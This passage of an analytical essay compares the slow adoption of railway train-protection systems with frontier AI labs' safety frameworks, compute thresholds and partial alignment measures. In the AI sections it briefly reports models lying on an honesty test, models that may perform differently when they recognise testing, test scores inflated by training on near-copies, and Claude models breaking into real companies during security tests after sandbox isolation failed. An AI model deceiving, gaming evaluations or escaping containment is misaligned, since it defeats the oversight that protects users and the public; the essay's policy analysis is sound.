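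The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that this change would exempt about 10,000 of the roughly 70,000 miles that the law first covered. The change probably accounts for much of the difference between 70,000 and the final 57,536, though the first figure counts miles of track and the second counts miles of route. Trackside equipment costs about $50,000 a mile on a new line. At that rate, leaving out 10,000 miles would save around $500 million.

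Rerouting was better for safety than running at 79 mph, because it moved the most dangerous cargo onto lines that would have PTC. A leak like the one at Graniteville became less likely on the lines that no longer carried the gas, but crews there could still collide with other trains, as they had at Anding. Rerouting was a cheaper way to achieve the law's purpose if Congress mainly wanted to protect people from poison gas, but a loophole if it also wanted to protect train crews.

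### The Seoul deadline

The closest equivalent to the PTC deadline for frontier labs was a promise by sixteen companies, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish safety frameworks. Four more companies joined later. Each framework was to define the risks the company would consider intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that threshold. The companies agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

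Many of the companies missed the deadline or only partly met it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not done everything they promised. That February, xAI published a draft that was mostly placeholders, and it published a fuller version in August, six months late, according to Gallagher.

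Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute counts one of the three, Z.ai, as having published a framework, so the exact number is disputed.

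Twelve out of twenty compares well with the railroads' performance in 2015, but publishing a policy is far easier than equipping 18,000 locomotives. Each company also wrote its own thresholds and so strongly influenced how hard its task would be, whereas a railroad couldn't meet the PTC deadline by redefining a collision.

### What the frameworks bind companies to

Most frameworks contain few firm commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company could reach 54% by adopting the best practice found in the group on every criterion.

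The low scores come partly from vague language. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and none does well at stating how much risk the company will accept. The frameworks give especially little detail on loss of control, the risk that alignment techniques are supposed to reduce. Stelling and colleagues found that companies usually describe planned research instead of measures they will apply.

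These scores measure written commitments, so a company with good practices and a vague document would score badly. The criteria also assume that AI companies should manage risk as older industries do, although those industries had decades to learn. But a framework has to be specific if outsiders are going to hold a company to it. Progress on PTC was easier to check because anyone could count the miles of track on which it was operating.

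Gallagher describes two cases that show how companies have treated their own thresholds. xAI's framework said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model says things it doesn't believe. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to models built for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

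That last figure is just below a threshold, like a train running at 79 miles per hour. This could be a coincidence, and a reduction from well above 50% would still be an improvement. The coding model is a clearer failure. An AI agent that writes and runs software can do real damage by lying about what it has done, so being built for coding was a poor reason to exempt it.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's own framework. Critics said this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability, which means the safeguards may never be triggered.

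Gallagher's article draws on the Midas Project's work and argues for stricter rules, so it presents the companies' conduct unfavourably. OpenAI's reading of its framework may have been sincere. The larger problem is that a lab can settle such a dispute in its own favour before release, whereas the railroads needed a new regulation to exempt their 10,000 miles.

### The European timetable

Laws such as California's SB 53 have begun to replace promises. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

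The AI Act introduces its duties in stages:

| Date | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can fine those developers |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

The Act set August 2026 as the date for most of its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and the railroads had made a similar argument about PTC components. The proposal did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so it gave frontier labs no extra time to manage the risks of the models themselves.

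European fines are also large enough to matter. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. But neither law requires a lab to use a particular alignment technique, and a company could satisfy either law with a framework that barely covers alignment.

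### Thresholds for training compute

Both laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need the most attention. A common approximation for pre-training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of text

Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times as many, and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Its main duties apply to frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

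A lab can easily measure compute before anyone has tested the finished model. Compute used to be a reasonable guide to capability, but it is becoming a worse one. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

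Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms account for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is far below California's threshold and only just above Europe's.

This is different from running trains at 79 miles per hour. A railroad slowed its trains only because of the rule, but a lab wants to use less compute with or without a rule, because compute is expensive. Kaplan's account therefore doesn't show that Anthropic kept its training runs small to escape SB 53, a law it had supported. Slowing a train also makes it a little less dangerous, but training a model with less compute doesn't make it less dangerous if its abilities are the same.

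| Threshold | What companies did | Would they have done it without the rule? | Did the danger fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train control at 80 mph | Planned to run some trains more slowly | Probably not | Slightly |
| PTC on lines carrying poisonous gas | Moved the gas to other lines | Mostly not | Yes for gas leaks, no for collisions between other trains |
| 10²⁶ training operations | Trained models more efficiently | Yes | No |

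A lab could still deliberately stay below the compute thresholds, for example by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations when it would otherwise have continued. An outsider who hadn't seen the lab's plans would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary efficiency.

SB 53 almost certainly still covers Anthropic as a company. The law applies to a developer that has trained or begun to train even one frontier model, and Kaplan wrote that most, not all, of the 2026 models were below the threshold. Anthropic has also published a framework to comply with the law, and its revenue is far above $500 million. Making its next model more efficient would not end its duty to publish and follow that framework.

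Coverage of each model is less secure. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report, including its risk assessments, when it releases a new frontier model. If a Claude model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations by the law's method of counting, Anthropic would not have to publish that report, even if the model was its most capable. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but doing so for that model would be voluntary. A company that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable its models were.

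The European law leaves fewer gaps. Its threshold is 10²⁵ operations rather than 10²⁶, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms improve. California's remedy is slower. A state agency must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but legislators have to enact them.

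Lawmakers could base the threshold on a model's measured abilities instead of compute. That would track the danger more closely, and better algorithms would not make it obsolete. But test results are much easier to dispute than a count of operations, as OpenAI's dispute over its cybersecurity safeguards shows, and a model may do worse if it recognises that it is being tested. A law could use both measures by requiring labs to test models above a low compute threshold and basing any further requirements on the results.

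## Systems that were partial, switched off or overridden

A railway can install safety equipment on time and still leave its passengers with little protection. The express train that crashed at Southall, west of London, in 1997 had two safety systems on board, but neither was in use. In other crashes the equipment worked but did not cover the mistake the driver made. A count of equipped trains doesn't show either problem, and a list of the alignment techniques a lab uses may not show them either.

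### How TPWS stops a train

TPWS, Britain's substitute for full ATP, relies on pairs of radio loops laid on the track, which work only when the signal is red. Dyer describes the sequence:

1. The train passes over a loop some distance before the signal, which starts a timer on board.
2. If the train reaches a second loop before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and the brakes come on.
3. Another pair of loops at the signal itself brakes any train that passes, whatever its speed.

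For example, if the first two loops were 20 metres apart and the timer ran for one second, the equipment would brake any train going faster than 20 metres per second (about 45 mph).

The overlap is the stretch of clear track, usually 200 yards (183 metres) long, between the signal and the first place beyond it where the train could hit something. Basic TPWS could stop a train travelling at 74 mph within the overlap if the brakes slowed it at 12% of the acceleration of gravity. Such a train needs about 465 metres to stop, so braking has to begin about 280 metres before the signal, which is why TPWS needs the speed trap as well as the loops at the signal.

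Faster trains cannot stop in that distance. If the brakes come on at the same place and the driver does nothing, the speed left at the end of the overlap, in miles per hour, is:

speed left = √(v² − 74²)

| Speed when the brakes come on | Speed at the end of the overlap |
|---|---|
| 74 mph | 0 |
| 90 mph | 51 mph |
| 100 mph | 67 mph |
| 125 mph | 101 mph |

About a third of British track mileage allowed speeds above 75 mph, and many trains braked less well than the calculation required. Cullen and Uff's inquiry therefore suggested extra loops on high-speed lines if trials went well.

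A fault in TPWS can leave a train without automatic braking, and the driver may not know. Ordinary signalling, by contrast, fails to a safe state.

### Most of the benefit for a fifth of the cost

According to Riddington and colleagues, Railtrack estimated in 1999 that TPWS would prevent around 65% of the accidents caused by passing red signals, at around 20% of the cost of ATP. In 2002 a minister told Parliament that the industry put the reduction in risk at over 80%. The two estimates may be compatible, because TPWS slows some trains that it can't stop, which can make a crash less deadly without preventing it.

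According to Railtrack's figures, a pound spent on TPWS would buy more than three times as much safety as a pound spent on ATP. This advantage shrank as TPWS became more expensive. Its benefit-cost ratio of 0.18 was only 50% higher than ATP's 0.12, though the two appraisals used different assumptions.

In service, TPWS did very well. Evans reports that from its installation to early 2012 Britain had no fatal accident that ATP would have prevented. To see how much this proves, suppose that without TPWS there would have been 0.4 such accidents a year, which fits Dyer's figure of fewer than one every two years. Over eight years we would expect 3.2. If accidents happen at random, the probability of having none is:

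P(none) = e^(−expected number)

| Share of accidents that TPWS prevents | Expected in eight years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 65% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 53% |

Eight years without a fatal accident would be surprising if TPWS had no effect, though other improvements could also have helped. But we can't tell from the record whether 65% or 80% is more accurate.

### How a good stopgap weakened the case for ATP

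When a cheap system has already removed most of the harm, a full system costs as much as before and has less left to prevent. The 1994 appraisal implied that ATP would cost about £14 million per life saved. If TPWS had already removed a share p of the deaths and damage, the same calculation becomes:

cost per life = (482 − 32 × (1 − p)) / (32 × (1 − p))

This gives a cost of £42 million per life saved if TPWS removes 65% of the harm, and £74 million if it removes 80%. According to Riddington and colleagues, a 2002 industry report put the cost of installing the European system, ETCS, on an accelerated timetable at £75 million per life saved. The match with £74 million is partly luck, since the ETCS figure is for a newer system at later prices, but the industry said its figure was so high because TPWS was in place.

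Evans concludes that the case for full train control in Britain now rests almost entirely on other benefits, such as running more trains on the same track. He adds that these benefits have been hard to measure.

Passenger groups told the inquiry that once companies had paid for TPWS, they would have little reason to hurry with ETCS. The groups said the cheapest course would be to wait until signals and trains wore out, which could delay general installation by 30 years. Railnews (2026) reported in June that engineers were still fitting ETCS on the southern part of the East Coast Main Line, one of the country's main high-speed routes, long after the inquiry's target of 2010.

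TPWS is not the only reason for this delay, since ETCS had its own problems of cost and capacity.

### Southall

The express that crashed at Southall on 19 September 1997 had better equipment than most British trains. It had a cab warning system, the Automatic Warning System (AWS), and the full ATP that British Rail had chosen for its Great Western pilot. The driver passed a red signal, and the train hit a freight train, killing seven people.

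Staff had turned off the Automatic Warning System (AWS) on the train that crashed at Southall because of a reported fault that nobody had repaired. The Southall inquiry found that trains often ran with AWS switched off, and that faults occurred on Great Western services almost ten times a week.

The ATP was not in use either, although it would have prevented the crash. The government had promised in 1995 to keep the pilots in service, but Dyer writes that before the crash there was neither the will nor the commitment to bring the Great Western pilot into full operation, and the company came close to abandoning it. The crash gave the company the incentive it had lacked to bring ATP into operation, which it did, though the equipment still had reliability problems.

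At Southall, the expensive work of designing the equipment and fitting it to the train was already done. The railway still had to maintain it, fix its faults and insist that crews use it. This work is easy to neglect because it produces nothing new to announce. The railway also let the express run without AWS or any equivalent protection. A stricter rule, such as forbidding trains to run at full speed with their warning systems off, would have made each fault inconvenient enough to repair.

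### The Bronx derailment

On 1 December 2013 a commuter train on New York's Metro-North railroad entered a 30 mph curve in the Bronx at 82 mph and derailed, killing four people. The NTSB found that the driver, who had an undiagnosed sleep disorder, had fallen asleep.

The line had working train control that showed the signals inside the cab and braked any train going faster than they allowed, which kept trains a safe distance apart. But it did not enforce the lower speed limit at the curve, and because no other train was in the way, it did not brake the train. The sideways force on a train in a curve rises with the square of its speed, so at 82 mph the force was about seven and a half times what it would have been at the limit.

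Within days, Metro-North changed its signalling so that the existing system would enforce the speed limit at that curve. How quickly it did this suggests that cost had not been the main obstacle, at least there. Full PTC would also have prevented the derailment, because it enforces speed limits. Railways originally built their signalling to prevent collisions, and such a system can work perfectly for years without protecting against a different danger.

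### The collisions of 2026

On 19 June 2026 a train from Corby to London ran into the back of a stationary one near Bedford, killing its driver and injuring more than 160 people. A fault in the stationary train's AWS had triggered its brakes, according to Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026). The track circuit detected the stationary train, and the signal behind it turned red.

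The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates British rail accidents, published an interim report in October. Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* summarises its main findings:

- The signal was correctly showing red.
- The Corby train passed it at about 58 mph and was accelerating.
- The driver first braked about 10 seconds before the collision, at about 76 mph.
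- The train was still travelling at about 50 mph when it hit.

RAIB is still investigating why the train passed the signal. In June it said it couldn't yet tell what the AWS had indicated to the driver. *RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning* (Turner, 2026) reports that the October report found the driver had acknowledged a warning. The article seems to mix up the two trains in places, so this detail may be unreliable. If it is right, AWS behaved as designed, because it leaves the braking to the driver once he acknowledges the warning.

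The drivers' union, Aslef, said that TPWS had not been installed on that part of the railway and would have prevented the crash. Morning Star's early report, *Driver past red signal at 76mph moments before hitting back of train*, includes this claim, which is not a finding by RAIB. The 76mph in the headline is the speed at which the driver later braked.

A rough calculation supports the second half of the union's claim. Even if the train accelerated briskly, at 0.5 metres per second squared, it needed about 480 metres to go from 58 to 76 mph. It covered about 280 more while braking, so it ran at least 760 metres past the signal. If TPWS had been working at the signal and on the train, the brakes would have come on by the time the train passed the signal at 58 mph. They would then have stopped it in about 290 metres at the braking rate the inquiry assumed.

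Installing TPWS only at selected signals was a sensible way to save money, and by 2003 it covered 42% of signals. Engineers choose the signals where a mistake is most likely to cause a collision, such as those protecting junctions. A signal on plain track normally protects only against a collision with the train in front, which is rarer.

In the second collision of 2026, on 28 October, a train run by Renfe, the Spanish state operator, hit a stationary train run by its competitor Iryo on the high-speed line south of Madrid, killing dozens of people (Hindustan Times' *Spain's first high-speed line, the systems that keep trains apart* (2026)). The newspaper's explainer raised the possibility of an error, but it was published the same day and is no substitute for an investigation. Until investigators establish what the line's protection systems did, the crash is not evidence for or against any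 of them.

Full ATP can fail too. In October 2024 two trains collided near Talerddig in Wales, on a line equipped with ETCS, and a passenger died. RAIB described it as the first fatal collision between trains in Britain for more than 25 years (*Report 08/2026*, 2026). ETCS triggered emergency braking, but the wheels slid on the rails. In September 2026 RAIB began examining a fault in ETCS near Welshpool that left the system less safe when it should have stopped the trains, known as a "wrong side failure".

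### Partial protection at the labs

Labs have similar gaps, and the widest is between the safeguards on public models and those on internal ones. When Claude models broke into real companies during security tests, they were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions. Testers have good reason to remove these safeguards, since they want to know what a model can do without them. But in the four misconfigured tests, removing them left isolation from the internet as the main protection, and that had failed. This was the same mistake as at Southall, where the express ran with its warning system off and nothing in its place.

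The share of requests a safeguard covers can overstate how much risk it covers. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a lab's public models handle 95% of its requests and an unreleased model handles 5%. The unreleased model is more capable and can change the lab's own code, so it carries half the risk. A technique that the lab applies only to its public models covers 95% of requests but only half of the risk.

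Audits can also finish too late. In its response to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that some outside testing had finished only after broad internal use. Such an audit can still change the public release, but it can't protect the lab from its own earlier use of the model. If outside testers have only a few days before a release, the lab may also have no time to retrain the model if they find a problem, and would have to either delay the release or publish the bad result in the system card.

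Auditing earlier can work much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that early versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions from the companies deploying them. Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. As with the ATP at Southall, the company had a remedy it wasn't using, but it found the problem in testing and corrected it before release.

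Labs also apply some methods to only some of their models. Sometimes this is reasonable, much as a railway might put ATP on its busiest lines first. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make weapons than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It is less reassuring when a model lacks a method only because it was released earlier, since the method can't protect people from that model unless the lab retrains or withdraws it. Anthropic has trained every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 with documents about its constitution, but that did not change the models it had already released.

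Outsiders may not be able to see these gaps. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, METR's reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Passengers in 1997 similarly could not tell from the platform whether the train's AWS was on. To find out whether a lab has adopted a technique, an outside auditor therefore needs to ask which models it covers, including internal ones, how often staff turn it off, and what they do when it is off.

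Some labs have begun to treat internal use of their models as a risk in itself. Anthropic says it limited its staff's use of a new model while it strengthened the safeguards, which is roughly what the railway should have done with a train whose AWS had failed.

### When a partial measure is worth having

A cheap partial measure prevents some harm soon, but it may delay a full one. Suppose that harm continues at a steady rate, and that without the partial measure a full system would arrive in T years and remove all of it. The partial measure removes a share p immediately but delays the full system by D years. It reduces the total harm as long as:

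D < T × p / (1 − p)

Britain finished installing TPWS in 2003, and the inquiry wanted ETCS on the fastest trains by 2010, so T is about seven years. If TPWS prevents 65% of the harm, it was worth having as long as it delayed ETCS by less than 13 years. If it prevents 80%, the limit is 28 years.

ETCS is already at least 16 years late, but TPWS almost certainly didn't cause the whole delay. The 2010 date was ambitious, and the industry had other reasons to miss it. If TPWS had caused the whole delay, it would have done more harm than good on the lower estimate, but the good safety record up to 2012 favours the higher one. TPWS was probably the right decision, and its years of protection outweighed the loss of pressure to install ETCS.

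The same calculation is less favourable for a partial alignment technique. It assumes that the remaining harm stays constant, which is roughly true on a railway. If models become more capable, the share of risk that a technique misses could grow while a better one is developed. The technique may also be weakest where the harm would be greatest, just as TPWS is weakest at high speed. A method that prevents 80% of the misbehaviour seen in current models might prevent much less of the harm from a model that can recognise when it is being tested.

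A partial technique can also remove pressure to fix a problem by making it harder to see. Training a model on near-copies of a test does this, because the score improves while much of the problem remains. With TPWS, the problem stayed visible because railways kept counting signals passed at danger even when the brakes came on in time. They could see how often they were relying on TPWS, and investigators could look into the worst cases. A lab that uses a barrier as a stopgap could likewise record every action the barrier blocks and publish the totals. If the number kept rising, staff and regulators would have a reason to keep asking for better training even though nothing had yet gone wrong.

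## Countries and industries that adopted sooner

Britain and the United States may have been unusually slow to adopt ATP. By 2009 several European countries reported having it on nearly all their track, and some other industries have adopted safety devices within a few years.

### What the European figures count

The share of track with ATP in 2009 varied enormously, according to the European statistics that Evans cites:

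| Country | Share of track with ATP, 2009 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.2% |
| France | 47.2% |
| Germany | 90.0% |
| Italy | 92.4% |
| Netherlands | 99.0% |

Railways tend to equip busy lines first, so the share of trains protected can be higher than the share of track. In France, 79.1% of train-kilometres ran with ATP in 2007.

A bigger problem is that countries counted very different equipment. The Dutch reached 99% with ATB, a system from the 1950s that falls well short of full ATP. It brakes the train if the driver ignores a signal to slow down, but even light braking by the driver is enough to prevent this, and it does nothing below 40 km/h. The Council for Transport Safety's *Collision between two passenger trains in Dordrecht* (2001) describes how a double-decker train left a platform at low speed, passed a red signal without ATB intervening and ran into another passenger train,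 injuring six people.

Britain's 4.2% leaves out TPWS, which would have been more useful than ATB at Dordrecht because it also brakes slow trains. After another collision in 2004, the Dutch industry planned to fit about 1,000 of its riskiest signals with two transmitters each, one at braking distance and one just before the signal, to stop trains if the signal was red. The Dutch Safety Board's *Through Red in Amsterdam* (2005) calls this a return to an old and primitive principle. The Netherlands, the country with the most ATP, was therefore adding something much like TPWS, the British stopgap.

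Adoption within one country can differ widely between systems. In its first railway safety report, Luxembourg stated that 100% of its main signals had an improved version of an older warning system and 48% had ETCS.

The European Union Agency for Railways has since redefined its categories to make the figures more comparable. Its *Report on Railway Safety and Interoperability in the EU* (2024) lists Germany, Spain, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Romania as having the highest level of protection on more than 90% of their networks. But the report warns that some of the data may be wrong, and the highest level includes systems that, like TPWS, check speed only at certain points. Britain lagged behind its neighbours, though by less than the 2009 figures suggest.

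### Why the Netherlands and Japan started early

The Netherlands and Japan both acted after rail disasters in 1962. At Harmelen in the Netherlands, a train passed a red signal, and the resulting collision killed 92 people. At Mikawashima in Tokyo, a freight train ran past a red signal and derailed, and a passenger train hit it. Almost six minutes later, a third train ran into the wreck and the passengers walking along the track. That accident killed 160 people, according to Nakao's *Multiple train collision at Mikawashima*.

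Dutch investigators recommended ATB partly because the network had become too busy to rely on drivers alone. Dutch trains ran more than 70 million kilometres in 1962, on a network that de Vos (1963), in *The Latest Signalling Developments and the Modernisation of Signalling*, puts at 3,250 km. Each kilometre therefore carried about 59 trains a day:

70,000,000 / (3,250 × 365) ≈ 59

In the 2000s Britain had 89 trains a day per kilometre of route, compared with 54 in the European Union and 17 in the United States. Low traffic density therefore can't explain the British refusal, but it helps explain the American delay, because a kilometre of trackside equipment protected about a fifth as many trains there as in Britain.

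State ownership doesn't distinguish the earlier adopters either. The Dutch and Japanese national railways were state-owned in 1962, but so was British Rail when it concluded that ATP was poor value.

Equipment renewal is a more promising explanation. Evans notes that ATP is especially expensive to add to existing signalling. By 1963 the Dutch had replaced all their steam locomotives and electrified 65% of their passenger lines. Much of the fleet was therefore new, which probably made ATB cheaper to install.

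The Dutch started early, but they introduced ATB gradually over 35 years, nearly three times as long as American railroads took to install PTC after the 2008 law. Japan was much quicker. Nippon Foundation's *Transition of Automatic Train Protection Devices* dates the nationwide adoption of automatic train stop to 1966, four years after Mikawashima, and reports that the system greatly reduced collisions and derailments.

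Japan's equipment was also much simpler. On most lines it sounded an alarm, then braked the train only if the driver failed to acknowledge it within five seconds. It therefore had the same weakness as Britain's AWS.

### The second system took longer

Japan and the Netherlands both struggled to replace their first systems with better ones. Japanese engineers began testing a version that supervised the train's speed in 1980. An accident in 1984 led them to improve it, and it entered service in 1988, according to the Nippon Foundation. In 2005 a commuter train derailed on a curve on the Fukuchiyama line, killing 107 people. The next year the government required train stop equipment that could enforce speed limits, and railways finished installing it in June 2016, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Railway Traffic Accident Trends*.

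In the Netherlands, railway managers told a hearing in 1993 that a new version of ATB with continuous speed supervision was nearly ready and that they expected to install it urgently across the network. Installation would have cost about 2.5 billion guilders and taken more than ten years. Then European governments began developing ETCS as a common standard, and the Dutch set their own system aside "without any transparent decision", according to the Dutch Safety Board.

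Meanwhile, Dutch drivers passed about 150 red signals a year until 1995 and 283 in 2004, although traffic had grown by only about 10% in seven years. The board took the transport minister's 2003 reply to its concerns to mean that passenger safety did not justify the cost of a modern system. The British position in 1995 was very similar, except that the Dutch already had a partial system. The Dutch cabinet did not decide on a replacement until 2014, when it planned to have the European system in all trains by 2022 and on the busiest lines by 2030 (Government of the Netherlands' *Introduction of new train protection in the Netherlands* (2014)).

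Belgium has gone further with ETCS than most countries. It sped up its work on train protection after a collision at Buizingen killed 19 people in 2010 (newmobility.news, *Rollout of cruise control on trains in Belgium almost complete*, 2025). By December 2025, ETCS covered all 6,399 km of main line, at a cost of about €2.8 billion, or roughly €440,000 a kilometre (newmobility.news, *Belgian rail network fully equipped with cruise control*, 2025). Germany reported 90% ATP coverage in 2009 but had ETCS on only 3.2% of its network in 2025 (EU Reporter, *EU railways*, 2026).

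Germany's older system is one reason not to hurry to adopt ETCS. Another is that track and trains have to change together, because a track owner can't switch off the old system while trains still need it. At the end of 2024, ETCS was working on about 10% of the main trans-European network and 19% of the EU's trains, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Third ERTMS Work Plan*. Companies had no plans to equip 51% of the trains (Railway Pro's *Only 19% of vehicles are equipped with onboard ETCS in the EU*).

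Delays of decades are normal for full speed supervision. Britain and the United States are unusual mainly because most of their lines went so long without even a simpler system.

### Kavach in India

India is installing its own form of ATP, called Kavach. By July 2026 the latest version, 4.0, was working on 2,490 route kilometres, including parts of the busy lines from Delhi to Mumbai and Howrah. Work was under way on another 21,937 route kilometres, so about a tenth of the planned total was finished (Prokerala's *Indian Railways recorded only 2 consequential train accidents so far in 2026-27* (2026)).

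The amount of equipment explains much of the pace of Kavach's rollout. The system needs a unit at every station, radio tags along the track, telecom towers and fibre-optic cable. Indian Railways is also equipping 7,435 locomotives and 1,200 multiple-unit trains. Because this one state railway owns nearly all of this, it doesn't have to persuade other companies to invest, but it still has to install everything.

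Installing Kavach early has created upgrade work. In September 2026 engineers finished upgrading 108 route kilometres from version 3.2 to 4.0, according to Odisha Diary's *Indian Railways Commissions KAVACH 4.0 for the First Time* (2026). Lines that waited avoided paying for both versions, but they had no protection in the meantime.

Cost is hard to judge from single contracts. A project in Gujarat covers 598 route kilometres for 1.4 billion rupees, or 2.3 million a kilometre, and is part of a programme worth 277 billion rupees (IANS' *Railways Approves Rs 140 Cr Kavach Safety Project in Gujarat* (2026)). If the programme covered only the 24,427 km finished or in progress, it would average about 11 million rupees a kilometre, so the Gujarat figure is probably only part of the full cost.

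### Continuous brakes and the Armagh disaster

Early British passenger trains had brakes on the locomotive and a few vans, and guards worked the van brakes by hand. A continuous brake lets the driver brake every carriage. George Westinghouse developed an automatic version in 1872. Like a track circuit, it fails to a safe state, because compressed air in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If the train breaks apart, the air escapes and the brakes come on.

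British railway companies had good evidence for continuous brakes by 1875, when trains fitted with them stopped in much shorter distances at a royal commission's trials at Newark. Railway inspectors urged companies to install them. From 1878 Parliament required companies to report regularly on how many vehicles had continuous brakes, but it did not require companies to install them.

Companies objected to the expense and disagreed about which brake was best. The choice mattered because carriages often ran from one company's line onto another's, and a carriage with the wrong brake interrupted the brake connection along the train. Some companies chose a cheaper vacuum brake that released instead of applying when the train came apart.

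On 12 June 1889 an excursion train with this cheaper brake stalled on a hill near Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear ten carriages to take the front of the train up the hill first. With only a hand brake to hold them, the rear carriages rolled back down into the next train, and about 80 people died, many of them children.

Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act less than three months later. The Act let the government require automatic continuous brakes on passenger trains, along with block signalling and interlocking, and companies complied within a few years. Before the Act, they had waited 17 years, even though better brakes also let them run faster trains.

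### Ground proximity warning

In the 1960s and early 1970s, airliners in good working order regularly flew into hills, water or the ground short of a runway because the crew had lost track of their height. Don Bateman, an engineer in the United States, developed a warning device around the end of the 1960s. It measured the aircraft's height above the ground with a radio altimeter and sounded an alarm for the crew to pull up if that height was shrinking too quickly.

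On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The US Federal Aviation Administration required the device on large airliners that month and gave airlines about a year to install it. It took six or seven years to get from a working device to general use.

The device was easy to install. Each aircraft needed one electronic unit connected to instruments that most jets already had, and airlines could install it without help from airports or other airlines. It also had serious faults. Early units gave many false alarms, so some pilots distrusted them, and they sensed only the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead.

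Engineers solved the second problem in the 1990s with a version that compares the aircraft's position to a stored terrain map. American regulators required it from 2000 and gave aircraft already in service until 2005. The partial system did not delay its successor for decades, as happened on the railways. The successor was also a single unit that airlines could swap in one aircraft at a time.

### Airbags

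Inventors patented airbags in the early 1950s, and General Motors had about 1,000 cars with them on the road in 1973. The company then offered airbags to the public as a roughly $200 to $300 option, but only about 10,000 buyers chose it in three years.

In 1970 the US government ordered carmakers to install restraints that worked without any action by the passenger, such as airbags, and then repeatedly postponed the deadline. A new administration cancelled the requirement in 1981. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled the cancellation unlawful, writing that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. A law passed in 1991 required airbags at both front seats of all new cars by the 1998 model year.

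Carmakers had some good arguments against airbags. Regulators estimated in 1977 that automatic restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Once most cars had airbags, the official estimate was 2,000 to 3,000, partly because far more people were wearing seat belts by then. Early airbags also inflated so forcefully that they killed nearly 300 people, mostly children and small adults, a danger manufacturers had warned about.

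Even the lower annual figure is about thirty times the death toll of the TWA crash. But a car crash usually kills only a few people, so no single crash forced Congress to act as the Armagh disaster forced Parliament to. Attitudes changed in the industry first. Chrysler, whose chairman had been a prominent opponent of airbags, made driver's airbags standard in its American-built cars around 1990 and advertised them.

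### The causes side by side

The table splits the delay in two. The first number is the time from a working version to a firm decision to install it, and the second is the time from that decision to general use. Many entries are rough. The costs of ATP, TPWS and PTC come from the appraisals described earlier.

| Case | Years to decide | Years to install | Cost | Proof of benefit | Dependence on others | Accident | Mandate | Benefit to the product |
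|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch ATB | Under 12 | 35 | High | Good | Low | Harmelen | Minister's decision | Little |
| Japanese train stop | Unclear | 4 | Moderate | Good | Low | Mikawashima | State railway's decision | Little |
| British ATP | Refused | – | 8.5 times benefits | Good | Low before privatisation | Clapham, not preventable | None | Little |
| British TPWS | About 1 | 4 | 5.5 times benefits | Good | High | Southall | 1999 regulations | None |
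| American PTC | About 20 | 12 | 20 times benefits | Good | High | Chatsworth | 2008 law | Little |
| Belgian ETCS | Unclear | About 15 | €2.8 billion | Good | High | Buizingen | Ban on unequipped trains | Some |
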